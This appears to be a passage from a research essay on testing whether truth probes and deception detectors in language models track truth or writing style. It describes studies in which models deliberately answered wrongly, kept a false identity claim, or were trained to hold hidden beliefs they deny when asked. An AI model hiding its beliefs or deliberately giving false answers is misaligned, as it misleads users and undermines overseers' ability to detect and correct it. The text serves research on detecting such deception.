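For a fair comparison, the same ten sentences should come before a true final claim in one version and a false one in the other. The reverse case, in which a true claim follows a long series of errors, also works.

This test can't show whether a probe tracks truth or what reliable writers in general would say, because other reliable writers would reject one source's mistake. Only an error that reliable writers share, like the claim that humans have five senses, can separate the two. In an invented corpus, for example, the sober documents might all give one person the wrong birthplace, while a larger number of slangy documents give the right one. A probe that tracks what reliable writers say should rate the wrong birthplace as more likely to be true.

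But the experiment has to define "right" in an invented world, where the most common answer isn't necessarily the true one. One possible solution is to adapt Krasheninnikov and colleagues' method, in which the correct definitions were the ones that fitted other text in the training data. If someone's birthplace also determines which language they speak in other documents, learning the correct birthplace helps a model predict those documents, however many others get the birthplace wrong.

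### What remains hard

Rewriting can change how plausible a claim sounds even when it doesn't change the meaning. "Reportedly" weakens a claim, and a tabloid headline about the melting point of tungsten is strange whether or not it is true. To control for this, researchers can compare claims that the checkers found equally plausible, or that have similar perplexity under the model. They can also remove the part of a probe's score that the model's uncertainty predicts. Kumar did this in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* and found that it changed the AUROC by at most 0.004. But if people find sober claims more plausible because sober writers are more often right, matching on plausibility removes part of the effect the experiment is meant to measure.

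A model may also infer the writer from the claim itself. "NASA faked the moon landing" suggests a conspiracy theorist even in the style of an encyclopedia, so no rewrite can give that claim a neutral author. Mundane errors, such as placing a city in the wrong country, make better test items because they don't suggest a particular group of writers. Comparing the two kinds of error is still useful, because if a probe gives conspiracy claims lower truth scores than mundane errors that the model rejects just as confidently, the probe may be responding partly to the writer.

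Researchers who evaluate lie detectors face a harder version of these problems, because they need to know what a model believes and sometimes what it intends. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that nobody yet has enough examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Apparent deception might be a trained reflex, like an opossum playing dead, or role-play. In one test, a user says that the right answer to a question about viruses will help build a bioweapon. Gemma 3 27B often answered incorrectly and then said it had done so on purpose, so it may not have been trying to deceive the user.

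Prompts can also change what a model appears to believe. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from Alibaba, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. Telling it to stop role-playing almost always worked on a set of more obviously fictional prompts. Testing for known falsehoods instead of deception avoids questions about intent, but they point out that it still requires knowing what the model believes in that context. The crossed test has the same problem, because a model that reads a breathless post as fiction or satire may treat the claims in it differently from the same claims in a textbook. One check is to follow each rewritten claim with a plainly worded question about the real world, although the earlier text may still influence the model.

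Cooney and colleagues tried to get better labels by training 13 models with hidden behaviours and using the models' written reasoning to check what they believed. One model believes the user is female. It uses feminine forms when translating into French and mentions the belief in its reasoning, but when asked, it says it doesn't know the user's gender. Control questions have the same format but cover topics on which the model has no hidden belief, such as the user's hair colour. These models are better evidence than most earlier ones. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven existing families of models trained to lie and found limited evidence that they believed the opposite of what they said.

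The detectors that used activations or output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.81 to 0.85 on lies that a prompt had requested. This fell to between 0.50 and 0.65 on the trained models. A language model that read the written reasoning did best, at 0.82, but partly because the researchers had selected models whose beliefs were visible there. They describe this as circular, because proving that a model believes something it denies is already a form of lie detection, so a test can include only lies that some method can detect.

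Choosing facts for a crossed test can introduce a similar bias. If researchers keep only the facts that a model gets right in sober prose, they select the cases where sober prose happened to work, and any other style will tend to look worse. They can avoid this by choosing the facts with questions written in a style that the test doesn't use. Keeping only facts that the model gets right also narrows the result, because it excludes everything the model can't answer or gets wrong, including misconceptions it has learned from people who believe them.
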